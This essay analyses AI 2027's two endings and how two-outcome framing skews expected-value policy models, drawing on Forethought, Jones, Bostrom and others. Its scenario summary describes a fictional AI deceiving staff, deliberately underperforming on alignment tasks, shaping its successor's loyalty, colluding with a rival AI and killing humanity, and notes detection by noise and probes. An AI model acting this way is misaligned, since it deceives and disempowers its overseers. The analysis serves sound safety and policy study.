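# How two-ending AI scenarios shape judgments and policy

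## What two-ending AI scenarios are and why authors write them

A two-ending AI scenario is a detailed story about the future of artificial intelligence that follows one course of events up to a decision and then splits into two endings, usually one disastrous and one hopeful. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues (2025). In it, the leading AI company finds signs that its most capable system is deceiving the staff. If the people in charge carry on, almost everyone is dead by mid-2030, but if they slow down, humans keep control and begin to settle the solar system. Authors choose the form partly because many people who would give up on an abstract argument will finish a story. The form's effect on these readers' judgments, and on the policies they come to favour, therefore matters.

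A *scenario* is a detailed account of one way the future could go, which need not be the most likely way. Military planners write scenarios about an invasion of Taiwan without predicting one. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, and people can check it afterwards. A *recommendation* is a claim about what somebody ought to do. The same text can be more than one of these, and readers can easily mistake one for another. Someone who writes a story in which two governments sign a treaty may expect them to sign it, wish they would, or neither.

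A scenario's *branch point* is the event or decision at which it splits into different continuations. An *outcome partition* is the way someone divides all possible outcomes into named groups before judging how likely or how good they are. "Extinction or survival" and "extinction, dictatorship, or anything else" cover the same futures, but only the second separates dictatorship from other kinds of survival. A *middle outcome* is anything between lasting catastrophe and clear success. For example, AI progress might level off, disasters might recur without becoming uncontrollable, a small group might end up with most of the power, or humans might lose control of some things and keep control of others.

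### The story up to the vote

*AI 2027* comes from the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit directed by Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He worked on the scenario full time with Thomas Larsen and the forecaster Eli Lifland. Romeo Dean helped part time, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The story starts in mid-2025 and soon proceeds month by month.

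Its leading American company is the fictional OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI systems that can do AI research, since each improvement then speeds up the next. In early 2026 these systems make OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50 per cent faster than it would be with human researchers alone. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of Agent-2, which narrows OpenBrain's lead. By June OpenBrain makes a year's algorithmic progress every month. By September, with 300,000 copies of Agent-4 running at about fifty times human thinking speed, it makes a year's progress every week.

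Agent-4 is *misaligned*, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers intended. Kokotajlo and colleagues trace this to its training, which mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. A small part of the training rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of questions with checkable answers, it cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up with whatever goals scored best, and it plans to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

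OpenBrain then finds inconclusive evidence against Agent-4. When testers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the original had been trying to do them badly. Probes of its internal states also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to.

In October 2027 a whistleblower passes the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government then sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives, which must decide whether OpenBrain should stop using Agent-4. Researchers tell the committee that the whole project now depends on a system that may be working against them. Their opponents reply that the evidence is thin and that DeepCent is only two months behind. At this point the reader can choose an ending on the website.

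### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs go away. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives in December 2027, probably the last month in which humans could have kept control. Hardly anyone notices. Over the next two years, cures appear for most diseases, poverty ends, and robots build factories that build more robots. The United States and China stop an arms race by agreeing to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1. Both systems that design it are misaligned, and the deal serves them. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons that kill nearly everybody.

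In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory and questions them separately. They can't agree on a story and tell contradictory lies, so the company shuts Agent-4 down. It brings in several dozen outside researchers and builds Safer-1. The new model makes AI research about 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, but it reasons in English, so people can read what it is thinking. Meanwhile, the President makes five trailing American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. A new training method produces a properly aligned model by January 2028, and a superintelligent descendant, Safer-4, follows in April.

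China's system, which is still misaligned, secretly offers Safer-4 a deal, and the two agree to divide the resources of outer space. Around 2030 the AI systems on both sides help bring about a bloodless coup in China. Elections follow, and countries join a world government that the United States clearly controls.

The "slowdown" ending delays superintelligence by only about four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. The vote changes how OpenBrain builds its next system much more than it changes the date. In an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Kokotajlo described the choice as one between an easy fix and a more thorough one, which fits the scenario better than "slowdown" does (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*).

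Both endings also include a US–China deal that AI systems negotiate and a new system, called Consensus-1, enforces. In both, a robot economy grows in special zones free of ordinary regulation. AI systems working inside the government handle the job losses so skilfully that workers are glad to make way for machines, and the two passages describing this are nearly identical except for the system's name. In each ending, one family of AI systems, or a merger of two, ends up in charge. Both also have a fast *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives nine months after the first superhuman coder.

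Comparing the endings therefore shows what might follow from the committee's vote if all of this holds, but not what would happen if several companies stayed level or if takeoff took ten years. The authors know this, and *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later AI Futures Project scenario, gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind.

A fast takeoff does much to make a two-ending story look natural. On the AI safety podcast AXRP, in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (August 2026), Lifland suggested that a fast takeoff may include some "lock-in moment" at which one actor, or a few, could settle how the future goes. Many AI systems might operate afterwards, but everything would have depended on that one choice. If so, a story with a single fork is a fair sketch of the situation. In a slow takeoff, people make many decisions and can see the results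 of the early ones before they make the later ones. Lifland's median for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was two years, with roughly a one-in-five chance of ten years or more. Lifland called the slower cases harder to analyse in some respects and less pressing, since people could deal with them later. That may be a good reason to write about fast takeoff first, but the slower cases are still worth readers' attention.

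### How the second ending came about

According to the preface, the authors wrote the first period, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They scrapped the result and started again many times, and this process eventually produced the race ending. They had not set out to write two endings, but they then added the other branch because they also wanted to show a more hopeful way for things to go "starting from roughly the same premises".

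The authors wrote the two endings to answer different questions. The race ending is their attempt at the most plausible continuation of the story. The slowdown ending starts from the same branch point and is their guess at the most likely path given that humans remain in control. Such a path can be quite improbable. For example, the most likely way for a given person to become a millionaire by next Friday may be to win a lottery, even though winning is very unlikely. However, the website shows the endings side by side, and its layout doesn't indicate that only the race ending is a best guess at what would happen next.

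Kokotajlo and Lifland described "most plausible continuation" a little differently. Kokotajlo told Lawfare (2026) that the story was the team's best guess, at each moment, about what would come next. Lifland's account on AXRP allowed for unlikely events. If some wild event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, an author who always writes down the likeliest thing will never include one. Yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52 per cent, so the uneventful story is the less typical one. The team tried to correct for this, though Lifland thought they had probably not gone far enough. They also had to choose specifics that they knew were individually unlikely. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the goals that the misaligned systems have in the story. On the large questions, such as whether the systems would be misaligned and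 whether the government would get involved, they tried to write what they thought most likely.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Lifland why the scenario had a second ending if the aim was prediction. Lifland recalled that it had seemed valuable to ask what success would look like and which decisions separated it from failure. He also said that a single ending might have made the authors seem more confident in it than they were, and he thought that working through both outcomes would appeal to a wider range of readers. Lifland is one of five authors and had to think back to recall these reasons more than a year after publication, but his account fits what the preface says about wanting to depict a more hopeful ending.

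While writing the second branch, the authors spent some time on a version in which humanity did not have to solve alignment in two or three months, but they could not make it realistic. A long slowdown needed geopolitical assumptions that none of their drafts made believable, so the published ending has a short slowdown and a good deal of luck. This failure is some evidence that a long slowdown is nearly impossible, since the authors knew the subject well and wanted the story to work. But it reflects what one small team found believable in 2024 and early 2025, and plenty of real events would have looked contrived in a draft.

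The authors said they thought the race ending was more likely. In a box just before the choice of endings, they write that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation and that they do not endorse many of the choices in either branch, though they do think it is better to vote for slowing down. In a closing note, they add that the slowdown ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions" and shows how humanity might muddle through. Kokotajlo went further in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. According to her summary, he warned that the so-called good ending is a "terrifying path" and not something to aim for.

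### Doom and success are poor labels

AI Futures Project has described the two endings of *AI 2027* in at least two ways. Its launch post, *Our first project*, said that one branch ends in AI takeover and the other in "utopia (sort of)". The post also warned against relying on "high-level abstractions like doom or utopia", and gave this as the reason for working things out in detail. A year later, AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a sequel that recommends a policy. It opens by summing up the earlier prediction as "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power", a description in which neither ending is good.

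The text supports both labels. By the end of the slowdown branch, poverty is gone and most people have what they need, but the Oversight Committee, a body of perhaps ten to twenty executives and officials, controls the AI systems. In a section on who rules the future, the authors describe how the committee might give up this power and how it might keep it, probably for good, and they judge that "both futures are plausible". The hopeful ending therefore contains a second branch point, which the authors leave open. It could lead to a fairly democratic world or to a permanent oligarchy with excellent public services. Whether that oligarchy counts as a success, a catastrophe or a middle outcome is a question of values.

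The race ending is similar. Nearly everyone dies in it, but Lifland, speaking to AXRP, put the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans below 50 per cent and said many of the authors were close to 50 per cent when they wrote the story. Keeping people alive would require very little of such a system. By these estimates, a takeover might be about as likely to leave humans alive but powerless as to kill them, but the story shows only the second outcome, which it describes in detail.

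Whether the two endings fall on opposite sides depends on how outcomes are grouped, even though the events in the story stay the same. If the groups are "AI systems in control" and "humans in control", the endings fall on opposite sides. If the groups are "power widely shared" and "power not widely shared", the race ending falls on the bad side and the slowdown ending could fall on either.

### Three ways to read a fork

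A reader can take three claims away from a story with two endings. These claims often appear together, but each could be true while the others are false, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The *two-outcome reading* is the claim that only two outcomes are possible. *AI 2027* does not assert this. Its front page describes the scenario as "one of many possible futures", and its authors mention exploring many other branches and invited readers to write their own. Whether the reading is true depends on how likely middle outcomes are and whether they would last or soon turn into one of the extremes. It could still be true if AI progress stalled for three years and then resumed, but a plateau lasting a century would be harder to reconcile with it.

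The *single-decision reading* is that one choice settles which outcome occurs. The two-ending form strongly encourages this reading because everything before the vote is shared and everything after it differs. Within the story, though, the vote to slow down is only the first of several things that must go right. The isolated copies of Agent-4 have to give themselves away. The new training method has to work within about three months. Safer-4 has to actually be aligned, although AI systems wrote most of the case for its safety and the researchers would have no way to tell if that case were wrong. China has to refrain from war, and the committee has to refrain from seizing power. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these five has an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have gone well. A vote to slow down would then lead to the good result about 33 per cent of the time.

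Whether the vote happens at all also depends on luck. In a note to the September 2027 chapter, which both endings share, the authors call it "very plausible" that nobody would catch Agent-4's scheming. In that case no memo would leak and the committee would have nothing to vote on. The authors still seem to believe that the vote can greatly improve the odds of a good outcome without guaranteeing one.

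The *even-odds reading* is that the two endings are about equally likely. Nobody involved has defended it, and the authors reject it because they think the race ending is more probable. But a reader who goes straight from the story to the choice of endings sees two options, each decided by a 6–4 vote, with no percentages attached. Whether such readers' estimates move towards 50% is a question about psychology that a careful preface can't settle. The answer matters even to someone who accepts the other two readings. If there were only two outcomes and one vote decided between them, a person who thought the committee had a 90% chance of choosing the race would still expect a much worse future than a person who thought the odds were even.

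## How counting only two outcomes changes a policy calculation

The *expected value* of a policy is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is under that policy. If the only possible outcomes are success, worth 1, and catastrophe, worth 0, a policy with a 60 per cent chance of success has an expected value of 0.6. A reader who takes the two endings of *AI 2027* as the only possibilities can therefore rank policies solely by their chance of avoiding catastrophe.

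Once there are middle outcomes, that number is not enough. Expected value is then

V = P × K

where P is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and K is the average value of the futures without one. K does not have to be 1. Someone could think that most surviving worlds will be mediocre and still rank policies correctly by P alone, provided that the worlds are equally mediocre under every policy. A two-outcome model can go wrong when a policy changes K, since it treats K as fixed.

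### An invented example

Suppose a government must choose between two policies. Policy S puts all advanced AI under one secretive state project, while policy B leaves it with several developers under common safety rules. The numbers in this example are all invented.

| | Value | Policy S | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Muddled but recoverable | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
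| Concentrated power | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe (P) | | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Average value if avoided (K) | | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Expected value (V) | | 0.32 | 0.36 |

S is better at avoiding catastrophe, but half of its surviving worlds end in concentrated power, compared with a tenth of B's. The expected value of S is 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the same sum for B gives 0.36. B therefore ranks above S, the reverse of the ranking in a two-outcome model.

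Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, shows how to separate the two effects. The difference in expected value between a policy x and a baseline b is (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb). The first term is the effect of changing the chance of catastrophe, and the second is the effect of changing the value of survival. Compared with B, S gains 0.072 by making catastrophe less likely and loses 0.112 by making survival worse, for a net loss of 0.04.

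This ranking depends on values that people dispute. S would rank above B if concentrated power were worth more than 0.36 instead of 0.2. Catastrophe could also be given a negative value, −c, perhaps because of the suffering involved. The expected value of S is then 0.32 − 0.4c and that of B is 0.36 − 0.5c, so S ranks above B when c exceeds 0.4.

Making catastrophe worse has the same effect on the ranking as moving the values of all the other outcomes closer together. If c is 10, rescaling the values so that catastrophe is 0 and flourishing is 1 again puts concentrated power at 0.93 and the muddled outcome at 0.96. The two-outcome model therefore suits someone who sees all survivable outcomes as close in value compared with catastrophe. People who care about the distant future don't necessarily see them that way. Extinction would prevent a vast number of future lives, but a permanent dictatorship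 might make a vast number of lives worse.

### When the simple ranking is right

If catastrophe is valued at 0, the policy more likely to avoid it has the higher expected value unless the other policy has a proportionally larger advantage in K. In the example, P is 20 per cent higher under S, but K is 35 per cent higher under B, so B has the higher expected value. If K had been only 10 per cent higher under B, the two-outcome model would have given the right answer.

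Forethought gives an example with a much smaller risk to survival. In it, terrorists with advanced bioweapons pose a 1 per cent risk of human extinction this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make civilisation permanently 5 per cent less valuable. Forming the government raises P from 0.99 to 1 but lowers the expected value from 0.99 to 0.95.

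This example targets *Maxipok*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Forethought accepts that the rule would be sound if possible futures fell into two tight clusters, one nearly worthless and one very good, and no policy could move a future outside them. It calls this condition Dichotomy. Bostrom had already written that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones.

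Whether the future is like that depends partly on facts, such as how likely middle outcomes are and how long they last, and partly on values. If there is a ceiling on how good a future can be, and any free and prosperous society comes close to it, then K will hardly vary among such societies. But K could still vary widely among futures with concentrated power because, as Forethought points out, a stable dictatorship could be worth almost anything, depending on what the dictator wanted.

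In the online discussion of *Against Maxipok*, one reader replied that the rule may be a valuable heuristic even if its strong form is false. That seems fair for a choice between two stockpiles of protective equipment for a pandemic, neither of which affects who governs, but it is much less convincing for the choice between S and B.

### Jones on growth and extinction

Some economic models of AI leave out middle outcomes. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), examines how much extinction risk would be worth taking for faster growth. In one of his models, a planner decides once whether to adopt AI. Without it, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With it, everyone dies immediately with probability δ. Otherwise, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year, and the death rate may also halve. Death has a value of 0, so the planner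 should adopt AI if (1 − δ) × U(AI) is greater than U(no AI), where U is total welfare over time. This is P × K with a single value for K after adoption.

The acceptable risk of extinction depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which Jones represents as γ. If γ is close to 1, the planner should accept up to a 35 per cent chance of extinction for faster growth alone. If γ is 2, the limit is 4.9 per cent. Even infinite consumption would raise that limit only to 7.1 per cent, because welfare has an upper bound when γ is 2. Halving the death rate raises it far more, from 4.9 to 29 per cent with 10 per cent growth.

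Jones mentions in the introduction that AI might leave humans behind as well as annihilate them, but the model includes only annihilation. Adding a middle outcome can change the conclusion greatly. A limit of 4.9 per cent means that successful AI raises total welfare by only about 5 per cent. Suppose that one surviving world in ten ends up under a lasting regime half as good as life without AI. Average welfare after adoption then falls slightly below welfare without it, so the planner should refuse even if there is no risk of extinction. If AI also halves the death rate, the gain is larger, and the same one-in-ten chance lowers the limit only from 29 to about 24 per cent.

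Jones does not present the cutoffs as firm answers. Jones wrote the paper to show which assumptions matter, and acknowledges in the conclusion that it leaves out delay and investment in safety, among other things. Small changes to the extinction risk can also reverse the results. In a simpler version of the model, with γ at 1 and an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, it is best to run the AI for 40 years, which makes consumption 55 times higher and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, it is best not to run the AI at all.

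Two years later, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) took the development of AI as given. In its model, people can spend money to lower a one-time risk of extinction, but this spending does not change the value of life afterwards. The baseline case has a 1 per cent risk at the end of ten years, which unlimited spending could halve. In that case, even people who care only about themselves should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP each year. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 per cent, although it was zero in a third of them.

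Assigning survival a fixed value is a reasonable simplification for research that makes AI systems safer and does little else. It is riskier for programmes that change who controls AI. The baseline spending lowers the risk of catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. A side effect that made surviving worlds a third of 1 per cent worse on average would cancel that benefit, and an equal improvement would double it. Such small changes matter because surviving worlds hold most of the expected value when catastrophe is unlikely.

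### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked a similar question about people alive today, but counted years of life instead of consumption. Bostrom assumes they will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If a launch goes well, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching now is then better than never launching if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the probability that everyone dies. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and goes on to more complicated models.

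The 97 per cent figure would change little in middle outcomes where people live long but worse lives. Bostrom's general formula includes a weight for quality of life, and if life after the launch were half as good as it is now, the limit would still be 94 per cent. It depends much more on whether survivors get the extra years. In a variant where life expectancy rises only from 40 to 60 years, the limit falls to about 33 per cent, and if those 60 years were also half as good, no risk would be worth taking. Most people could end up in a situation like that if rulers kept the new medicine for themselves.

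Other middle outcomes make the limit higher. Bostrom notes in a footnote that outside a binary scenario, x could stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A misaligned superintelligence might leave many people alive, so the tolerable chance of *misalignment* could plausibly be as high as 100 per cent on the paper's assumptions. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) similarly criticises Jones's models for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence will harm humans, without considering its incentives to help or harm them. Adding middle outcomes therefore tends to lower the acceptable risk if the modeller had been counting them as successes, and to raise it if they had been counted as catastrophes.

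Bostrom also calculates the best time to launch. Waiting lets researchers make AI safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, then by his basic formula the best wait is about nine years, by which time the risk is 19 per cent. Waiting that long raises expected remaining life from 700 years to about 910.

The formula leaves out any effect, good or bad, that the delay has on life after the launch. Bostrom discusses such effects outside the formula. For example, an exemption for national security might concentrate power, or the machinery for enforcing a pause might push the world towards totalitarianism. If the delay made the years after the launch 23 per cent less valuable, the whole gain from waiting would disappear. Forethought suggests that slowing AI down could instead improve those years by giving people more time to deliberate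 before they make irreversible decisions.

### Models with more than two outcomes

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the future more finely. In the April 2026 version of the paper, they start with the probability p₁ that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives within some period. If it does, it takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals then conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they do not, there is still a probability p₄ that the system cannot correct its goals when circumstances change. The chance of doom is

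p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The remaining futures fall into three groups. If the AI never arrives, growth stays much as it is. If it arrives without taking over, growth is faster but not explosive. Explosive growth that benefits people, which Growiec and Prettner call cornucopia, happens only if the AI takes over and its goals are good and stay correctable.

Two forecasts can therefore give doom a similar probability but differ widely on the other outcomes. In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, all four probabilities are 50 per cent, which gives doom a 19 per cent chance, cornucopia 6 per cent, fast growth under human control 25 per cent, and ordinary growth 50 per cent. Another puts doom at about 20 per cent, fast growth under human control at 70 per cent, and ordinary growth at zero. They note that such forecasts are not equivalent for human welfare.

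They find that a planner with what they consider realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might forgo this kind of AI if the risk could not be eliminated. That conclusion depends on the planner having a tolerable middle option, a world without AI takeover in which consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year. But they argue that competition would make it hard to keep humans in charge for long once such AI existed. If they are right, the safer option may require never building it.

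Their model adds middle outcomes, but not the ones that separate S from B. They group permanent human disempowerment with extinction and leave out accidents and deliberate misuse. They note that even a well-meaning AI could leave many people badly off, because maximising average welfare would produce a very different society from maximising the welfare of the worst-off person. But their main welfare comparison uses humanity's total consumption, so it does not distinguish a future in which everyone is comfortable from one in which a few people own nearly everything.

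Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives the value of survival a much larger role. It counts a future as a catastrophe only if its value is within 0.1 per cent of zero, on a scale where the best feasible future is 100 per cent. Nearly every middle outcome therefore affects K. Forethought uses an illustrative 80 per cent chance of survival and an average value of 10 per cent if humanity survives. Raising the average value by one percentage point is then worth eight times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point. The 10 per cent figure is a judgment, and the argument is much weaker for anyone who thinks most surviving worlds would be nearly as good as possible. Forethought also concedes that the value of survival may be harder to influence.

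A policy can change K even if it makes no individual world better or worse. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19 per cent, or badly run, with a 38 per cent risk and a future worth 1 per cent. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95 per cent chance that they saved a badly run world. The expected value of the world they saved is therefore only 1.9 per cent, compared with an average of 10 per cent across the two kinds of world. Better-run worlds could instead face the higher risk, but Forethought thinks this less likely.

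### Policies before and after the branch point

A scenario with one branch point also limits when a policy can matter. A policy can change which ending happens only before that point, because the ending is fixed afterward.

A vote to slow down in *AI 2027* leads to success only if the five later steps also go right. If each step has an illustrative 80 per cent chance of going right, such a vote has a 33 per cent chance of success. If the chance of a vote to slow down is 50 per cent, the overall chance of success is about 16 per cent. A campaign that raised the chance of that vote to 60 per cent would bring the overall chance to 20 per cent. Raising each of the five later steps to 90 per cent instead would bring it to 30 per cent. Someone who believed that the vote settled everything would see no value in work on the later steps, and would expect the campaign to add ten percentage points to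 the chance of success when it would add about three.

The assumption of a single branch point is more defensible if risk falls permanently afterwards. *Charting the precipice* describes this view as fairly common among people who worry about existential risk from AI, who believe that misaligned AI makes the danger high now but that aligned AI would probably deal with the other threats too. Getting past the branch point would then be enormously valuable. A civilisation that survived this century would last only four more centuries on average if it faced a 20 per cent risk of extinction in each of them, but about a thousand more if the risk were 0.1 per cent.

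In one of Growiec and Prettner's illustrations, the chance of doom is 48 per cent, and almost half of that comes from AI systems that take over with good goals and later go wrong. If a story ended when the company built an aligned AI, all of those worlds would count as saved, and work on keeping AI systems correctable would look much less useful than it is. The same is true of other policies that people must adopt early but whose benefits come late. Forethought suggests, for instance, that major treaties on space resources or the rights of digital beings should expire unless governments renew them.

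A single decision also leaves no chance to learn from testing. In one of Bostrom's later models, nobody knows how dangerous a new system is, and researchers test it repeatedly as they make it safer. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. On average, this gives better results than in the same model without tests. But the tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision when the system fails.

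## Whether outcomes between catastrophe and success are likely and lasting

Middle outcomes belong in a policy calculation only if they are reasonably likely, and how long they would last also matters. Suppose AI leaves the world in an unsatisfactory condition, such as rule by a few companies, and each year there is a 5 per cent chance that this condition ends in either catastrophe or clear success. It would last 20 years on average, with about an 8 per cent chance of lasting 50. Twenty years is a large part of anyone's life, but to someone who cares mainly about the next million years, those years hardly matter in themselves compared with whether catastrophe or success follows.

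People who think the future has only two outcomes, catastrophe or success, can argue either that outcomes in between are unlikely or that they would soon end.

### Fast takeoff and the lock-in moment

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. Developers train such systems instead of designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose the resulting goals, and very few possible goals would involve keeping people alive. Developers would also get only one try, since nobody could correct a system that had already taken over. If this is right, people can avoid extinction only by not building superintelligence. But a world without superintelligence could take many forms, some of them tyrannical or poor.

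Lifland's argument for a split is less bleak. In a fast takeoff, there may be a lock-in moment when one actor or a few can settle how the future goes. Lifland also gave AXRP some reasons to expect power to be concentrated in a few hands by then, but called this an intuition that might be wrong. A two-month lead is very large when progress is that fast. A company with better AI gets more out of each chip, so it could afford to buy chips from its rivals. A government that relied on one company's systems might also help that company crush the others.

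Shortly before Lifland described the lock-in moment, Filan, the host, had raised an opposing argument from an earlier guest, Guive Assadi. Assadi expects many AI systems with different goals, which would have to trade with one another under something like property rights. They would have a selfish reason to respect human property, even after humans became economically useless. Each would expect better systems to replace it, and if it helped rob the obsolete, its successors might later rob it too. People could then live comfortably on what they own while machines ran nearly everything, which would be a middle outcome. Lifland objected that intelligence has limits, so the systems would not always expect better successors. Filan answered that it might take ages to reach those limits.

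Even if there is a lock-in moment, the outcome may not be extreme. The moment determines who decides, and those people could choose almost anything. A committee that controlled the only superintelligence might share its benefits equally, keep most of them, or give everyone a pension but no vote. If the committee chose a middle outcome, lock-in would make it permanent.

*Beyond Existential Risk*, a Forethought paper by Will MacAskill and Assadi, uses lock-in to argue against a two-way split of outcomes. It rates lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. Advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely because software can copy itself exactly, store backups in many places, and check its present goals against the original version. If a group that holds a star system can defend it against much stronger attackers, the first division of territory in space might also be permanent.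 Even a dictator who was secure for only ten years could use them to gain another twenty, and if advanced AI arrived during those twenty, the dictatorship might never end.

One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the online summary of the paper, doubted that lock-in would be so complete. The commenter argued that an AI system with fixed values would keep gathering evidence, and that new experience might change what its concepts mean. The system might also have reasons to act partly at random, which would give the world repeated chances to escape lock-in. If so, mediocre regimes would be less permanent than Forethought fears, and so would good ones.

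*The future will be weirder than that*, a post addressed to animal advocates, divides futures by how strange they are rather than how good. It considers only two futures plausible. Either AI progress slows down, or superintelligence makes the world radically strange, with digital minds and structures that enclose stars. The post rules out a future in which factory farming continues alongside transformative AI. But a strange world could still be wonderful, dreadful or somewhere in between.

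### Whether good enough futures become excellent

Bostrom's maxipok rule, which tells altruists to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, depends on most outcomes having either high or low value, with few in between. Bostrom has suggested that one reason to expect this split is that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. Forethought takes this to mean that a civilisation good enough to achieve 1 per cent of the best possible value would probably go on to achieve 90 per cent.

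The economic argument for such convergence is that people gain less from extra spending on themselves as they grow richer, while someone who wants to help others can always help more. Anyone with even a weak wish to do good might therefore devote nearly all of an enormous fortune to it. Forethought replies that some selfish desires, such as the desire to live as long as possible, may not level off, and that people with moral aims can have the wrong ones. They might, for example, build endless temples to their god. An immortal dictator might also learn what is good and not care, or avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded.

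Another defence of the split relies on a limit to how good a future can be. Most people would not give up a world of a hundred billion free, happy and peaceful people for a gamble with a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction and a 0.1 per cent chance of something better. This suggests that such a world already has much of the value a future could have. But there does not seem to be a similar limit to how bad a future can be. Ten solar systems in which everyone is in agony seem about ten times worse than one. Bad futures would then vary enormously, and making a terrible one less terrible could matter a great deal.

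The opposite assumption could also produce two clusters. If the best use of resources creates thousands of times more value than typical uses, then every future that misses it is close to worthless by comparison. Forethought is agnostic about whether it does. In one survey, over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, but perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and pleasure may work similarly. This defence also has an odd result for policy, since it might group a free and comfortable society with extinction.

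Forethought's more general objection is that different groups may divide up the future's resources. If the best use of those resources is vastly better than the rest, the future is worth about a tenth of the maximum when people who pursue that use control a tenth of the resources, and about a third when they control a third. Nothing pushes these shares towards 0 or 100 per cent.

In the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, one reader argued that division could support the rule. With a huge number of independent groups, good and bad territories would average out, so most surviving worlds would have about the same total value and nobody could change it much. The future would then almost certainly be mediocre, but policymakers could still rank policies by the chance of survival. This fits the earlier result that a two-outcome model goes wrong only when a policy changes the average value of survival.

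Another reader proposed a weaker version of Bostrom's split, in which most things that could lock in a worse future would leave it less than 10 per cent as good as it could have been, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. This version seems more plausible, but it makes maxipok depend heavily on what counts as an existential catastrophe. In the hypothetical choice between policies S and B, counting concentrated power as a catastrophe would cut the chance of avoiding one to 30 per cent under S and 45 per cent under B, so following the rule would mean choosing B instead of S. Anyone using this form of maxipok would have to judge how bad a dictatorship would be before applying the rule.

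### Catastrophe without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control without a sudden jump in AI abilities or a coordinated betrayal. Economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need human work. Around 60 per cent of US GDP pays for labour, and wages help fund the consumer spending that guides production.

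If AI systems do most of the work, states no longer depend on people's labor. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, like states that live on oil revenue now. Firms that keep people in charge of decisions lose business to firms that don't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people who depended on those payments would have less power over the government than taxpayers have.

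Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than today and enjoy low crime and efficient public services. They still vote, but AI systems make most of the real decisions, and nearly all economic growth serves purposes unrelated to people. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land and energy, or because the state comes to treat them as a nuisance.

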